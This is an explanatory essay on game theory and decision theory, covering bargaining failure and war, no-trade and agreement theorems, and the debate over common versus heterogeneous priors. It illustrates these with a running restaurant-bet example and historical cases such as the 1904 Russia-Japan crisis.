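# Betting and trade as alternatives to conflict between agents with different prior beliefs

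## Disagreement, wagers and the cost of fighting

Two parties in a dispute, such as states, litigants, firms or AI systems, can fight over what they want or agree to divide it. Fighting uses up resources, so an agreement should be able to leave both better off. Agreement becomes difficult when the parties disagree about who would win, because each expects to do well in a fight and demands a large share to avoid one. One possible remedy is a wager, in which the parties keep their different beliefs and let the division depend on a later event. Work on this subject comes from game theory, the economics of trade and the study of war.

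### Priors, information and common knowledge

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it starts from, before it takes its particular evidence into account. For example, if Anna gives a new restaurant a 50% chance of surviving its first year before she has looked at the menu or asked about the rent, that 50% is her prior.

*Private information* is evidence that one agent has and the other lacks. For example, Ben might know from seeing the lease that the rent will double in the autumn.

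Agents have *heterogeneous priors* if their starting probabilities differ and would still differ after they had shared all their evidence. For example, Anna might start at 50% and Ben at 20%, even though both have read the same figures on restaurants and neither knows anything the other does not. Most of game theory rules this out by assuming a *common prior*, which means that all agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. Economists sometimes call this assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi (Skaperdas 2006, *Bargaining versus Fighting*).

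A disagreement comes from different priors, rather than different information, if it would remain after both sides shared all their evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a 50% chance that the restaurant will survive, and Ben drops to 20% after reading the lease. If he shows it to Anna and she drops to 20% as well, the disagreement is gone. Now suppose they start at 50% and 20% with nothing hidden. In the opening week both see a full dining room, which both consider twice as likely if the restaurant will survive as if it will fail. By Bayes' rule, each of them doubles the odds of survival. Anna goes from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%, and Ben from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%, which leaves them 33 points apart. Enough further evidence could bring both close to certainty, but as long as they agree on how strongly each piece of evidence counts, Anna's odds will remain four times Ben's.

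The test is harder to apply in practice, because people usually exchange opinions and not the evidence behind them. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012) models a group whose members have different priors and different evidence, and who truthfully announce their beliefs in rounds until nobody revises any more. If the members know one another's priors, they can work out everyone's evidence from the announcements, and any remaining disagreement comes from the priors alone. If they don't know the priors, they can't fully separate prior from evidence in each announcement. When the priors are also statistically independent of one another, some of the evidence is never revealed, however long the members talk. Disagreement that persists after a long discussion therefore doesn't prove that people have different priors.

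Sethi and Yildiz give the O.J. Simpson murder trial as a real example of open and lasting disagreement. In surveys by Brigham and Wasserman, 54% of white and 10% of black respondents thought Simpson guilty or probably guilty when jury selection began in 1994. The figures were 70% and 12% by the end of the closing arguments, and 63% and 15% some days after the acquittal. The gap was therefore slightly wider after a year of public evidence. This looks like a difference of priors, but the respondents may also have had different experiences of the police and the courts, and those experiences are evidence too. Skaperdas counts experiences that people cannot easily communicate as a source of different priors, although strictly speaking they are private information.

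A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if all the members know it, each of them also knows that the whole group knows it, and the same holds at every further level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows. Similarly, Anna and Ben may disagree for months without noticing, but when one offers a bet and the other accepts, their disagreement becomes common knowledge, and the theorems on betting depend on this.

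### Wagers and contingent contracts

A *wager*, or bet, is an agreement to transfer something between the parties depending on how an uncertain event turns out. Suppose Ben will pay Anna 20 euros if the restaurant survives the year, and Anna will pay Ben 20 euros if it closes. Anna thinks the restaurant has a 67% chance of surviving and Ben thinks it has a 33% chance, so each expects to gain about 7 euros. Both are glad to make the bet, even though one of them will lose 20 euros.

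A *contingent contract* is an agreement whose terms depend on a later event, and a wager is the simplest kind. The restaurant's landlord may expect a busy year and want a high rent, while the cook expects a quiet one and offers little. They can agree on a low basic rent plus a supplement that the cook owes only if takings pass a certain figure. The landlord expects to collect the supplement, and the cook expects not to owe it. *It's a Bet!*, a study of negotiators, describes such an agreement as a bet that builds on the negotiators' differences. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, lists as one advantage that the parties can "live with" their differences instead of having to agree on a forecast.

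The lease also has other purposes. It gives the cook a kitchen, and the supplement shifts some of the risk of a bad year to the landlord. Anna and Ben bet only because they disagree. Economists call trade motivated only by a difference in beliefs *speculative trade*.

### Why costly fights are a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) found it insufficient to say, as is common, that states fight when they expect to gain more than they spend. He pointed out that both sides lose something in any war, so both would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and avoid those losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they fail to reach such an agreement.

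In a simple example, two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 points. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side bears a cost of 10 points, win or lose. Both believe that each side has a 50% chance of winning. A party's *fighting value* is what it expects to get from fighting, given its own beliefs and after subtracting its own costs. Here it is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 for each. A will not accept less than 40, and neither will B, so A can get at most 60. Both sides will accept any division that gives A between 40 and 60 points, and these divisions make up the *bargaining range*. Its width of 20 points equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting.

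In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the prize, the range of shares for A that both parties prefer to fighting runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If fighting has any cost, some split in this range is better for both. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no party could do better, in its own judgment, without another doing worse. A costly fight between parties who agree on the odds is therefore never Pareto optimal.

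In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100 and fighting costs each of them $20, so the range of possible settlements runs from $30 to $70. Costlier fights leave more room for settlement, and Skaperdas suggests that the severe cost of nuclear war has helped to prevent one so far. But the costs in the formula are relative to the stakes, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if it expects little damage.

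The range exists whatever each party holds at the start. If A holds 75 points, B would rather fight than accept the remaining 25, because its fighting value is 40. But A would rather hand over 15 points and keep 60 than fight for an expected 40. Slantchev (2014) shows in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, that even a party that is sure to lose keeps some bargaining power. If A is certain to win, its fighting value is still only 90, because it would lose 10 points by fighting, so B may be able to keep as many as 10.

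Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. First, there must be a true probability of victory, and the parties must know that one exists. Second, they must be neutral or averse to risk, meaning that they don't prefer a gamble to receiving its average value for certain. (In the 100-point example they are neutral, and risk aversion would widen the range.) Third, the prize must be divisible, which a throne with two claimants is not. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, since states can compensate each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. He mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided internal wars by allocating construction contracts among families by lottery.

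### Two reasons why a bargain can fail

If a peaceful division always exists, why do the parties sometimes miss it? Fearon accepts two main answers.

One is private information together with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose that A and B still agree that each has a 50% chance of winning, but B's cost of fighting may be either 10 or 30 points and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or answer with war. B will concede up to 60 points if its cost is 10 and up to 80 if its cost is 30, so A can guarantee peace by demanding 60. But suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 30. Demanding 80 then gives A a 60% chance of 80 points and a 40% chance of its fighting value of 40, an average of 64. A therefore does better by demanding 80, and accepts a 40% risk of a war that leaves both worse off than a settlement that gave A, say, 55 points.

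B could try to prevent this by telling A its true cost of fighting, but A would learn nothing from the statement, because B gains by claiming the low cost whether or not it is true. A signal that only a resolute party would send, such as mobilising troops, is more believable, but it can also make war more likely.

Strong parties may also have a reason to look weak. Slantchev describes how China moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in 1950, marching by night. Revealing them might have kept the United States out of the North, but the United States might instead have bombed them, and China had no air cover. China kept them hidden, so the Americans saw no sign of preparation and advanced into a war they had tried to avoid.

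Greater intelligence would not obviously help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies Fearon's account to AI agents and points out that bargaining failures come from the incentive to keep information private, and that more capable agents would have the same incentive.

Fearon's other answer is that the parties may be unable to commit. Even if they know everything about each other, there may be no agreement that both would keep. Suppose that whoever strikes first in the 100-point dispute wins with a probability of 65%. Each side can then expect 65 − 10 = 55 points from a surprise attack. A *self-enforcing* agreement, one that every party prefers to keep at each later moment without an outside enforcer, would have to give each side at least 55 of the 100 points, which is impossible. With a reliable enforcer, they could still divide the prize equally and get 50 each, rather than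 the 40 each could expect from a fight at even odds. A similar problem arises when one side is growing stronger. It would like to promise moderation later in return for peace now, but once it is strong it will have reason to demand more, so the other side may prefer to fight before then.

Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this view of war as failed bargaining has replaced the older one in widely used textbooks, and that scholars now also apply it to civil wars and terrorism. They think its major challenge comes from doubts about whether the people who decide on war are rational.

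### When both sides expect to win

So far A and B have agreed on the odds. Suppose each now believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each side's fighting value rises to 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. Together they demand 120 of the 100 points available, so no fixed division can satisfy both.

This is a case of *mutual optimism*, in which the parties' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one. Some mutual optimism does no harm, since the saved costs can absorb it:

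| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Fighting value of each side | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 55% | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| 60% | 50 | exactly 50 |
| 70% | 60 | none |

To find the general condition, write *V* for the prize, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> for each side's estimate of its own chance, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> for the costs in points. The fighting values are *p*<sub>1</sub>*V* − *C*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>*V* − *C*<sub>2</sub>. The bargaining range is empty when they add up to more than *V*, and rearranging gives

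*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − 1 > (*C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>) / *V*.

The left side is the excess optimism and the right side is the total cost of fighting as a share of the prize. In the example, 0.4 exceeds 0.2, so the range is empty.

Slantchev breaks the excess optimism down further. Suppose A has a new weapon that nobody has tried in battle. A has an 80% chance of winning if the weapon works and a 20% chance if it does not. A thinks the chance that it works is five in six, while B thinks it is one in six. Each side therefore puts its own chance of winning at 70%. The excess optimism is the gap between the two opinions about the weapon (two-thirds) multiplied by the difference the weapon makes to A's chance of winning (0.6), which is again 0.4. Even a modest disagreement about a decisive technology can therefore be enough to rule out peace, while a wide one is harmless if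 it concerns something that hardly affects the outcome.

Russia and Japan came close to this situation in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon attributes the disagreement largely to private information. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved in the previous decade. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it meant to win would have endangered the plan.

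The condition for an empty range is the same whatever the source of the optimism, but the remedies differ. If A and B are at 70% because each has seen only half of the evidence, and the full evidence points to even odds, sharing it restores the range of 40 to 60. If they have different priors, they can share all their evidence and each remain at 70%. Fearon leaves this possibility aside. He follows Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information reach the same beliefs, and attributes any disagreement that different information doesn't explain to bias or limited reasoning. Skaperdas lists different priors as a separate cause of war.

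The disagreement that rules out every fixed division also gives the parties a reason to bet. If each is still 70% sure of its own victory, each will stake 10 points on it at even odds, since it expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. Private information alone does not lead rational traders to bet, and the theoretical study *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds that even when traders have both private information and a disagreement, trade follows the direction of the disagreement. The remaining question is whether A and B can find a wager that each values at 60 points or more and that they can carry out without fighting.

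## Why agents with a common prior do not bet

In the restaurant example, Anna put the chance of survival at 67% and Ben put it at 33% because they started from different priors. Two people with a common prior can arrive at the same figures if each has private information, and a bet at even odds then looks just as attractive to both. But if they are rational, and their rationality is common knowledge, they will not bet, because each learns something from the other's willingness to do so.

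### A bet that falls apart

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives an example with five possible signals, whose numbers also fit the restaurant. Suppose the restaurant will open on one of five streets, and Anna and Ben both know what happened to the last 100 restaurants on those streets.

| Street | Survived | Closed | District (known to Anna) | Nearest station (known to Ben) |
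|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | North | Park |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | North | Bridge |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Centre | Bridge |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | Centre | Harbour |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | South | Harbour |

Anna knows only the district and Ben knows only the nearest station, and each knows what kind of information the other has. Their common prior is the record of the 100 restaurants, half of which survived.

The restaurant is in fact in street 3. Anna knows it is in the Centre, where 20 of 30 restaurants survived, so she puts its chance of survival at 67%. Ben knows it is near Bridge station, where 10 of 30 survived, so he puts it at 33%. They consider the same 20-euro bet as before, with Anna betting on survival, and each again expects to gain about 7 euros.

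Now suppose they discuss the bet in rounds. In each round both say honestly, and at the same moment, whether they are still willing.

1. Both are willing. Anna would have refused if the restaurant were in the South, where only 5 of 25 survived, so street 5 is out. Ben would have refused if it were near Park station, where 20 of 25 survived, so street 1 is out. Neither changes their estimate, since both had already excluded these streets, but the exclusion is now common knowledge.
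2. Both are still willing. With street 1 out, Anna would have refused if the restaurant were in the North, because it would have to be in street 2, where only 5 of 20 survived. With street 5 out, Ben would have refused if it were near Harbour station, because it would have to be in street 4, where 15 of 20 survived. Streets 2 and 4 are therefore out as well.
3. Only street 3 remains, where 5 of 10 restaurants survived. Both now put the chance at 50% and expect to gain nothing. If they are even slightly averse to risk, both refuse.

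*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) shows that if two parties have a common prior, and it is common knowledge what kinds of information each may have, simply discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

Anna and Ben could also reach this result by reasoning alone. In Milgrom and Stokey's version, each works out when the other would accept, and both find that the bet can take effect only in street 3, where it is worth nothing.

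It is not enough for each to know that the other is willing to bet. Anna knows from the start that Ben is near either Bridge or Harbour, and his own information would make him willing to bet in either place. But she thinks the street may be number 4, in which case Ben would think it might be number 5, where Anna would be unwilling. Anna therefore doesn't know whether Ben knows that she is willing.

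### The agreement theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the underlying result in 1976. If two agents have a common prior, and the probabilities they now give to an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Such agents can still disagree if those probabilities are not common knowledge.

The theorem uses a set of possible states and, for each agent, a *partition* that divides the states into groups. An agent knows which group contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that group apart. In the example, Anna's groups are the districts and Ben's are the streets near each station. A set of states is *self-evident* if every agent knows that the true state is in the set whenever it is, which means that the set never splits any agent's group. A fact is common knowledge exactly when the true state lies in a self-evident set and the fact holds in every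 state of that set.

Streets 1 and 2 share a district, 2 and 3 a station, 3 and 4 a district, and 4 and 5 a station, so the only self-evident set contains all five streets. Anna would be unwilling to bet if the restaurant were in street 5, so her willingness is not common knowledge, even when the restaurant is in street 3.

To prove the theorem, let *M* be the smallest self-evident set that contains the true state, and let *E* be the event in question. If it is common knowledge that Anna gives *E* the probability *q*<sub>A</sub>, she gives it that probability in each of her groups inside *M*. The probability of *E* given *M* is an average over these groups, so it is also *q*<sub>A</sub>. *M* also consists of whole groups of Ben's, so by the same reasoning the probability of *E* given *M* is *q*<sub>B</sub>. With a common prior there is only one such probability, so *q*<sub>A</sub> = *q*<sub>B</sub>.

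Anna and Ben cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet, even if their exact probabilities are not common knowledge. If they did, Anna would expect to gain in each of her groups inside *M*, and therefore on average over *M*. Ben would likewise expect to gain on average over *M*. But whatever Anna wins, Ben loses, so their average gains over *M* must add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

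How the parties make a deal affects whether it becomes common knowledge. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, gives the handshake as a way to make a deal common knowledge instantly. But two traders who send orders to a market maker don't know, when they send them, whether a trade will follow. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) extends the no-trade result to traders who agree at different times, if it is common knowledge among them, as each one agrees, that the trade is acceptable to all.

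### Milgrom and Stokey's theorem

People also trade for reasons other than belief, such as insurance. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers any number of traders and any way of organising the trade. It has four premises:

- Before any private information arrives, the traders' holdings are Pareto optimal relative to contracts on *payoff-relevant* events, meaning events that affect what the traders own or how much they value it.
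- Every trader is neutral or averse to risk.
- At the time of the trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that nobody would rather do without it.
- The traders agree on how likely each signal is, given each payoff-relevant event. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs *concordant*.

Under these premises every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading, and if all are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade. Milgrom and Stokey mention that the economist Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke about refusing to join any club that would accept him.

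Because the starting point is efficient, the agents have no reason to trade except the hope of a favourable bet. If it were not efficient, a farmer who still needed insurance against a bad harvest might gladly trade with someone better informed. The assumption about risk excludes people who enjoy gambling and would accept a bet with no expected gain.

For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that every trader finds a certain trade acceptable and at least one strictly prefers it. This is then true throughout a self-evident set *M*. Before the information arrived, the traders could have agreed to carry out the trade if *M* occurred and to do nothing otherwise. That contract would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, so the starting point was not efficient.

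The starting point is efficient only relative to contracts on payoff-relevant events, but *M* may depend on signals, so Milgrom and Stokey replace each payment with its average over the signals. Risk-averse traders like the averaged payments at least as much as the original ones. The averaged payments still balance because the traders agree on how often each signal occurs.

### Agreeing about signals but not about events

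Concordance is a weaker requirement than a common prior. Anna started at 50% and Ben at 20%, but their beliefs were concordant because they interpreted the full dining room in the same way.

The theorem applies only if Anna and Ben have already made all the bets they want on the restaurant's survival. Suppose each has 100 euros and values an extra euro half as much when they have twice as much money. They might agree that Ben will pay Anna 43 euros if the restaurant survives and that Anna will pay Ben 23 euros if it closes. Anna would then have 143 euros and Ben 57 if it survives, and Anna would have 77 and Ben 123 if it closes.

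At this point Anna would give up at most 0.54 euros in the event of closure for one more euro in the event of survival (odds of 1, multiplied by 77/143). Ben needs at least 0.54 euros to provide that euro (odds of 0.25, multiplied by 123/57), so they have nothing to gain from a larger or smaller bet.

Then Anna and Ben see the full dining room. Each doubles the odds they give to survival, and the rate at which each would exchange money also doubles, from 0.54 to 1.08. Anna now thinks survival is 67% likely and Ben thinks it is 33% likely, but because their rates are still equal, no additional bet would benefit them both.

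If they disagreed about the signal, they would bet again. Ben might think the crowd came for free meals, so the full room means nothing. His rate would stay at 0.54 while Anna's rose to 1.08, and both would want to increase the bet at any rate between the two. For public signals, Milgrom and Stokey show that no further trade can occur exactly when the traders agree on how strongly each signal favours one event over another.

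### If no bet is possible, is there a common prior?

An *agreeable bet* is one from which every party expects to gain, whatever it has learned. In finite models, such a bet exists exactly when the parties have no common prior. In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020), the economist Stephen Morris credits this result to his own 1991 thesis and to Nau and McCardle (1990). Yossi Feinberg discovered it independently, and Dov Samet found a geometric proof in 1998.

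In the geometric argument for two people, each probability distribution over the states is a point in space. Anna has one set of beliefs for each thing she might have learned. Any weighted average of these could have been her prior, because updating from it would lead her to exactly these beliefs. Her possible priors therefore fill a region without dents or holes, and so do Ben's. If the regions overlap, any point in the overlap is a common prior. If they do not, a flat surface fits between them. This surface corresponds to a set of payments, one for each state, whose expected value is positive at every point on Anna's side and negative at every point on Ben's. Anna accepts the payments, Ben takes the opposite side, and both expect to gain.

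If Anna and Ben have no private information, each region is a single point, at 67% and 33%. They will both accept a bet at odds given by any number between those points. At 40%, for instance, Anna pays Ben 40 cents for his promise of 1 euro if the restaurant survives. She expects to gain 27 cents and he expects to gain 7.

For the theorem, players have a common prior if a single prior could have produced their present beliefs, even if they started from different ones. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states. One player will learn whether the true state is among the first three or the last two, and the other will learn whether it is among the first two or the last three. The first player's prior gives 1/6 to each of the first three states and 1/4 to each of the last two, while the second player's gives 1/5 to each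 state. Once they have their information, each considers all the remaining states equally likely, as if both had started with 1/5 on each state. Before that, they could have bet on the last two states, to which they gave probabilities of 1/2 and 2/5, but afterwards no agreeable bet exists.

Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, finds the no-trade theorem circular if the agents never went through an earlier stage at which they held priors. In that case, a common prior has no separate meaning. By Feinberg's result, it means that the agents cannot have common knowledge that everyone wants to trade. The theorem then reduces to the empty statement that if agents cannot have this common knowledge, they cannot have it.

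### Where the argument fails in infinite models

Hellman and Pintér explain in *Charges and Bets* that the equivalence also holds in infinite models if the set of states is compact. For example, a bounded interval that includes its endpoints is compact, but the whole numbers are not. In other infinite models, a common prior still rules out agreeable bets, but agents without a common prior may also have none.

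Suppose the state is a whole number from 0 upwards. Anna knows which of the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and so on contains it. Ben knows whether it is 0 and, if not, which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and so on contains it. Each considers the two numbers in a pair equally likely. A common prior would have to give every number the same probability, which is impossible because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

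Now suppose each wants an expected gain of at least 1 euro. If the number is 0, Ben knows it, so Anna must pay him at least 1 euro. To average 1 euro over her pair, she must then receive at least 3 euros if the number is 1. By the same reasoning, Ben must receive at least 5 euros if it is 2, and Anna at least 7 if it is 3. The stakes grow without limit, so no bet with bounded stakes can give both of them that gain.

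The geometric argument fails because the two regions come arbitrarily close without touching, which leaves no gap for a separating surface. For example, one of Anna's possible priors is spread evenly over 0 to 999, and one of Ben's over 0 to 1,000. The difference between such priors shrinks toward zero as the ranges grow. Hellman and Pintér restore the equivalence for all infinite models by allowing *finitely additive* probabilities, which can give every single number a probability of zero and still give the set of all numbers a probability of 1. Anna and Ben do have a common prior of this kind.

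### What different priors change

When Anna and Ben have different priors and no private information, both will still want to bet after any number of rounds of discussion. Anna already knows that Ben's probability is 33% and why, so she learns nothing from his willingness to bet.

If they also have private information, they may be unable to bet even though their priors differ. In an example from Morris's 2009 talk, adapted here to the restaurant, both start out giving it a 50% chance of surviving, and Anna will receive a tip about whether it will. She thinks such tips are right 75% of the time, and Ben thinks 67%. They agree that Anna will predict the outcome. Ben will pay her 24 euros if she is right, and she will pay him 60 if she is wrong. She expects to gain 0.75 × 24 − 0.25 × 60 = 3 euros, and he expects to gain 4.

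Suppose instead that Anna trusts the tips less than Ben does, with the two percentages swapped. They could try reversing the payments, so that Anna pays 24 euros if she is right and receives 60 if she is wrong. If she predicts what the tip indicates, she expects to gain 4 euros and Ben expects to gain 3. But she would expect to gain 32 euros by predicting the opposite. Ben foresees this, so he refuses the bet. Their disagreement is as large as before, but they can bet on it only if Anna trusts the tips more than Ben does.

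In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) looks for conditions on information that rule out trade whatever the agents' priors. The simplest is that someone always knows the true value of what is at stake, since nobody else will then want to trade with that person. A weaker condition is both necessary and sufficient. For some threshold, one possible piece of information must show an agent that the value is above the threshold, and another must show the same agent that it is below. That agent's estimate then depends on what the agent has learned, so the estimate cannot be common knowledge.

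Galanis counts a deal as trade only if the parties' exact estimates differ and are common knowledge. Some bets are still possible under his condition. Suppose a restaurant can earn up to three stars, and Anna knows whether it will earn at least two. She expects 2.9 stars if it will and 0.9 if it won't, while Ben expects 0.4. If Ben offers to pay her 10 euros per star in return for 6 euros now, Anna will accept in either case, so Ben learns nothing from her acceptance and both still expect to gain.

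### Bets made before and after the information arrives

Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, studies which differences in priors lead to trade, and when. Zhang (2011), in slides with the same title, describes the order of events. The traders first reach an efficient allocation without knowing that signals will come. They then learn which signals are possible, receive them privately, and finally see them made public.

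Before the signals arrive, the traders have a reason to trade unless their beliefs are concordant. Once they have received their private signals, they have no reason to trade if their current beliefs could have come from concordant ones. After the signals become public, only the traders' beliefs given all the signals matter. The requirement for no trade becomes weaker at each stage, so some differences in priors lead to trade before the signals arrive but not afterwards, as in the five-state example.

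This seems to conflict with a theorem by Dow, Madrigal and Werlang (1990), in which new information leads to no trade however the priors differ. Neeman traces the conflict to different definitions of an efficient starting point. Dow and colleagues assume that the traders could already have contracted on everything, including the signals. Morris allows earlier contracts only on payoff-relevant events. Morris agrees that if people could have bet on an event before the information arrived, their different priors about that event will not lead to trade afterwards.

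Halevy (1998), in *Trade Between Rational Agents as a Result of Asymmetric Information*, proves this case without using probabilities. He assumes the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two contracts depends only on the states in which they differ. Suppose it were common knowledge in some states that everyone wanted to exchange an old contract for a new one. Then everyone would have preferred, from the outset, a contract with the new terms in those states and the old terms elsewhere, so the old contract would not have been efficient. Halevy also derives the theorem of Dow and colleagues from Milgrom and Stokey's. If contracts can depend on a signal, the signal is part of the payoff-relevant event, so everyone automatically agrees on its probability given that event.

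| Source | Contracts already made | Agreement required | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geanakoplos and Sebenius | None needed | Common prior | No bet survives discussion |
| Milgrom and Stokey | On payoff-relevant events | How likely each signal is, given each event | No new trade |
| Morris (1994) | On payoff-relevant events | Depends on the stage | Trade possible if the agreement is missing |
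| Dow and colleagues; Halevy | On everything, including signals | None | No new trade |

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, also find that the classical theorem holds under different priors, provided that rationality is common knowledge. The classical theorem assumes that the starting allocation is efficient, so this finding doesn't rule out a first bet between Anna and Ben. The first bet is usually the relevant one in a dispute, because the parties have rarely made earlier contracts on who would win a fight.

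Gizatulina and Hellman add that trade becomes acceptable if one party thinks there is even a slight chance that the other is irrational. Neeman had shown something similar for agents with a common prior. In the example of the five streets, suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other ignores what can be learned from an acceptance. Anna, in the Centre, must then allow for street 4, where a careless Ben would accept a bet that favours her. Given that he accepts, the chance of survival is (5 + 1.5)/(10 + 2), or 54%, and she expects to gain about 1.70 euros. Ben does the same calculation about street 2 and expects the same gain. They bet, although both are in fact careful.

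Limits on computation might have a similar effect. *Will AI Trade? (2025)* examines agents with bounded computing power, but it counts any failure to settle into an equilibrium as trade, a much looser meaning than an accepted bet. Neeman's result applies more directly to bets. It means that two people who bet after a long discussion may have different priors, or each may just suspect that the other has not thought it through.

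## Can rational agents hold different priors, and does this explain war?

Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 70%. If they disagree because they have seen different evidence, each should become less confident on learning that the other is also ready to fight. If they have different priors and no private information, neither learns anything from the other's readiness. So whether rational parties can go to war because both expect to win depends partly on whether rational agents can have different priors.

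### The case for a common prior

Harsanyi introduced the assumption of a common prior in the late 1960s, in his work on games whose players lack information about one another. Robert Aumann, its best-known defender, holds that if Anna and Ben have seen the same things, neither has grounds for a different estimate, so any disagreement must come from something that only one of them has seen. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) used the assumption to argue that players who reason this way will end up in a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which each does best by following a signal from a shared source, as drivers do at a traffic light.

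Theorists also have a practical reason to assume a common prior. Hellman quotes Samuelson's complaint that different priors give theorists enough freedom to generate "virtually any outcome". *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this. In the five-state example of the previous section, for instance, the two players' priors differ, yet no bet can attract both once they have their information.

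In *Why Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) summarised a result about the origin of priors. Two Bayesians must have the same prior if both believe that the process that formed their priors could just as easily have given each the other's. So Anna and Ben cannot both attribute their priors of 50% and 20% to a lottery that was equally likely to have swapped them. To keep different priors, they must also disagree about where those priors came from. Anna might think, for instance, that growing up in a family of cooks gave her a better starting point.

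### The case against

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both separately for each person. If Anna likes fish and Ben doesn't, economists don't look for a difference in information to explain it.

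The rules of probability do not determine a starting estimate either. Anna cannot consistently give the restaurant a 60% chance of surviving and a 60% chance of closing, and she can use Bayes' rule to revise her estimate after a full opening week. But she can follow both rules whether she starts with a 50% or a 20% chance of survival.

Faruk Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected to the common prior assumption on different grounds, distinguishing two readings of Aumann's model. The model may only describe what the players believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. In that case they never held a prior at an earlier stage, so the assumption that they shared one has no clear meaning. If there was such a stage, Gul argued, the model is no longer Bayesian in the usual sense. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior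 Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, tried to meet the first difficulty by restating versions of the assumption as conditions on the players' present beliefs, much as the betting theorem in the previous section does. This gives the assumption a meaning, but it is not a reason to think that rational people satisfy it.

Aumann replied to Gul in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In a passage that *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* cites as typical, he wrote that the common prior assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". In *The Common Priors Assumption*, the political scientists Fey and Ramsay (2005) draw the strong conclusion from this reply that only a common prior is appropriate if people see the world differently because of their education, culture and experience, and if they follow the rules of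 conditional probability. They ask what a different prior could be if it does not come from education, culture or experience.

Their conclusion follows only if everyone had the same prior before having any experience, which is the point in dispute. The conclusion would also be hard to apply, because even if Anna's whole upbringing counts as evidence, she cannot show it to Ben. Rational agents in the ordinary Bayesian sense can therefore hold different priors. A common prior is a further assumption, which may be reasonable for two analysts with the same training but less so for two states with different histories.

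### War between states with different priors

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam model two nations that bargain while holding different priors about which would win if they fought to a decisive end. According to their later summary, *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006), this difference is one of the basic causes of war in the model. Fighting gives both sides evidence, and as their beliefs converge they can settle.

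The untried weapon from the 100-point dispute illustrates the mechanism. A's prior that the weapon works is five in six and B's is one in six, so each side's fighting value is 60 points. Suppose A's chance of winning any single battle, like its chance of winning the war, is 80% if the weapon works and 20% if it does not. Suppose also that battles matter only as evidence, and that fighting on would always reduce each side's payoff by another 10 points.

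If A wins the first battle, both sides quadruple their odds that the weapon works. A's odds go from 5:1 to 20:1, and B's from 1:5 to 4:5. The fighting values are now about 67 for A and 43 for B, which still add up to more than the 100 points available, so no division can satisfy both sides. If A wins again, B's odds rise to 16:5, while A, already nearly certain, hardly changes its estimate. A's fighting value is now about 69, but B's has fallen to about 24, so any division that gives A between 70 and 75 points will end the war.

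Fey and Ramsay object that models explain little if they attribute war to different priors. They argue that saying nations fight because they have different priors is much like saying they fight because they like to. A theorist who instead assumes a common prior has to show what each side saw and why their beliefs diverged and later converged.

### The same event, different estimates

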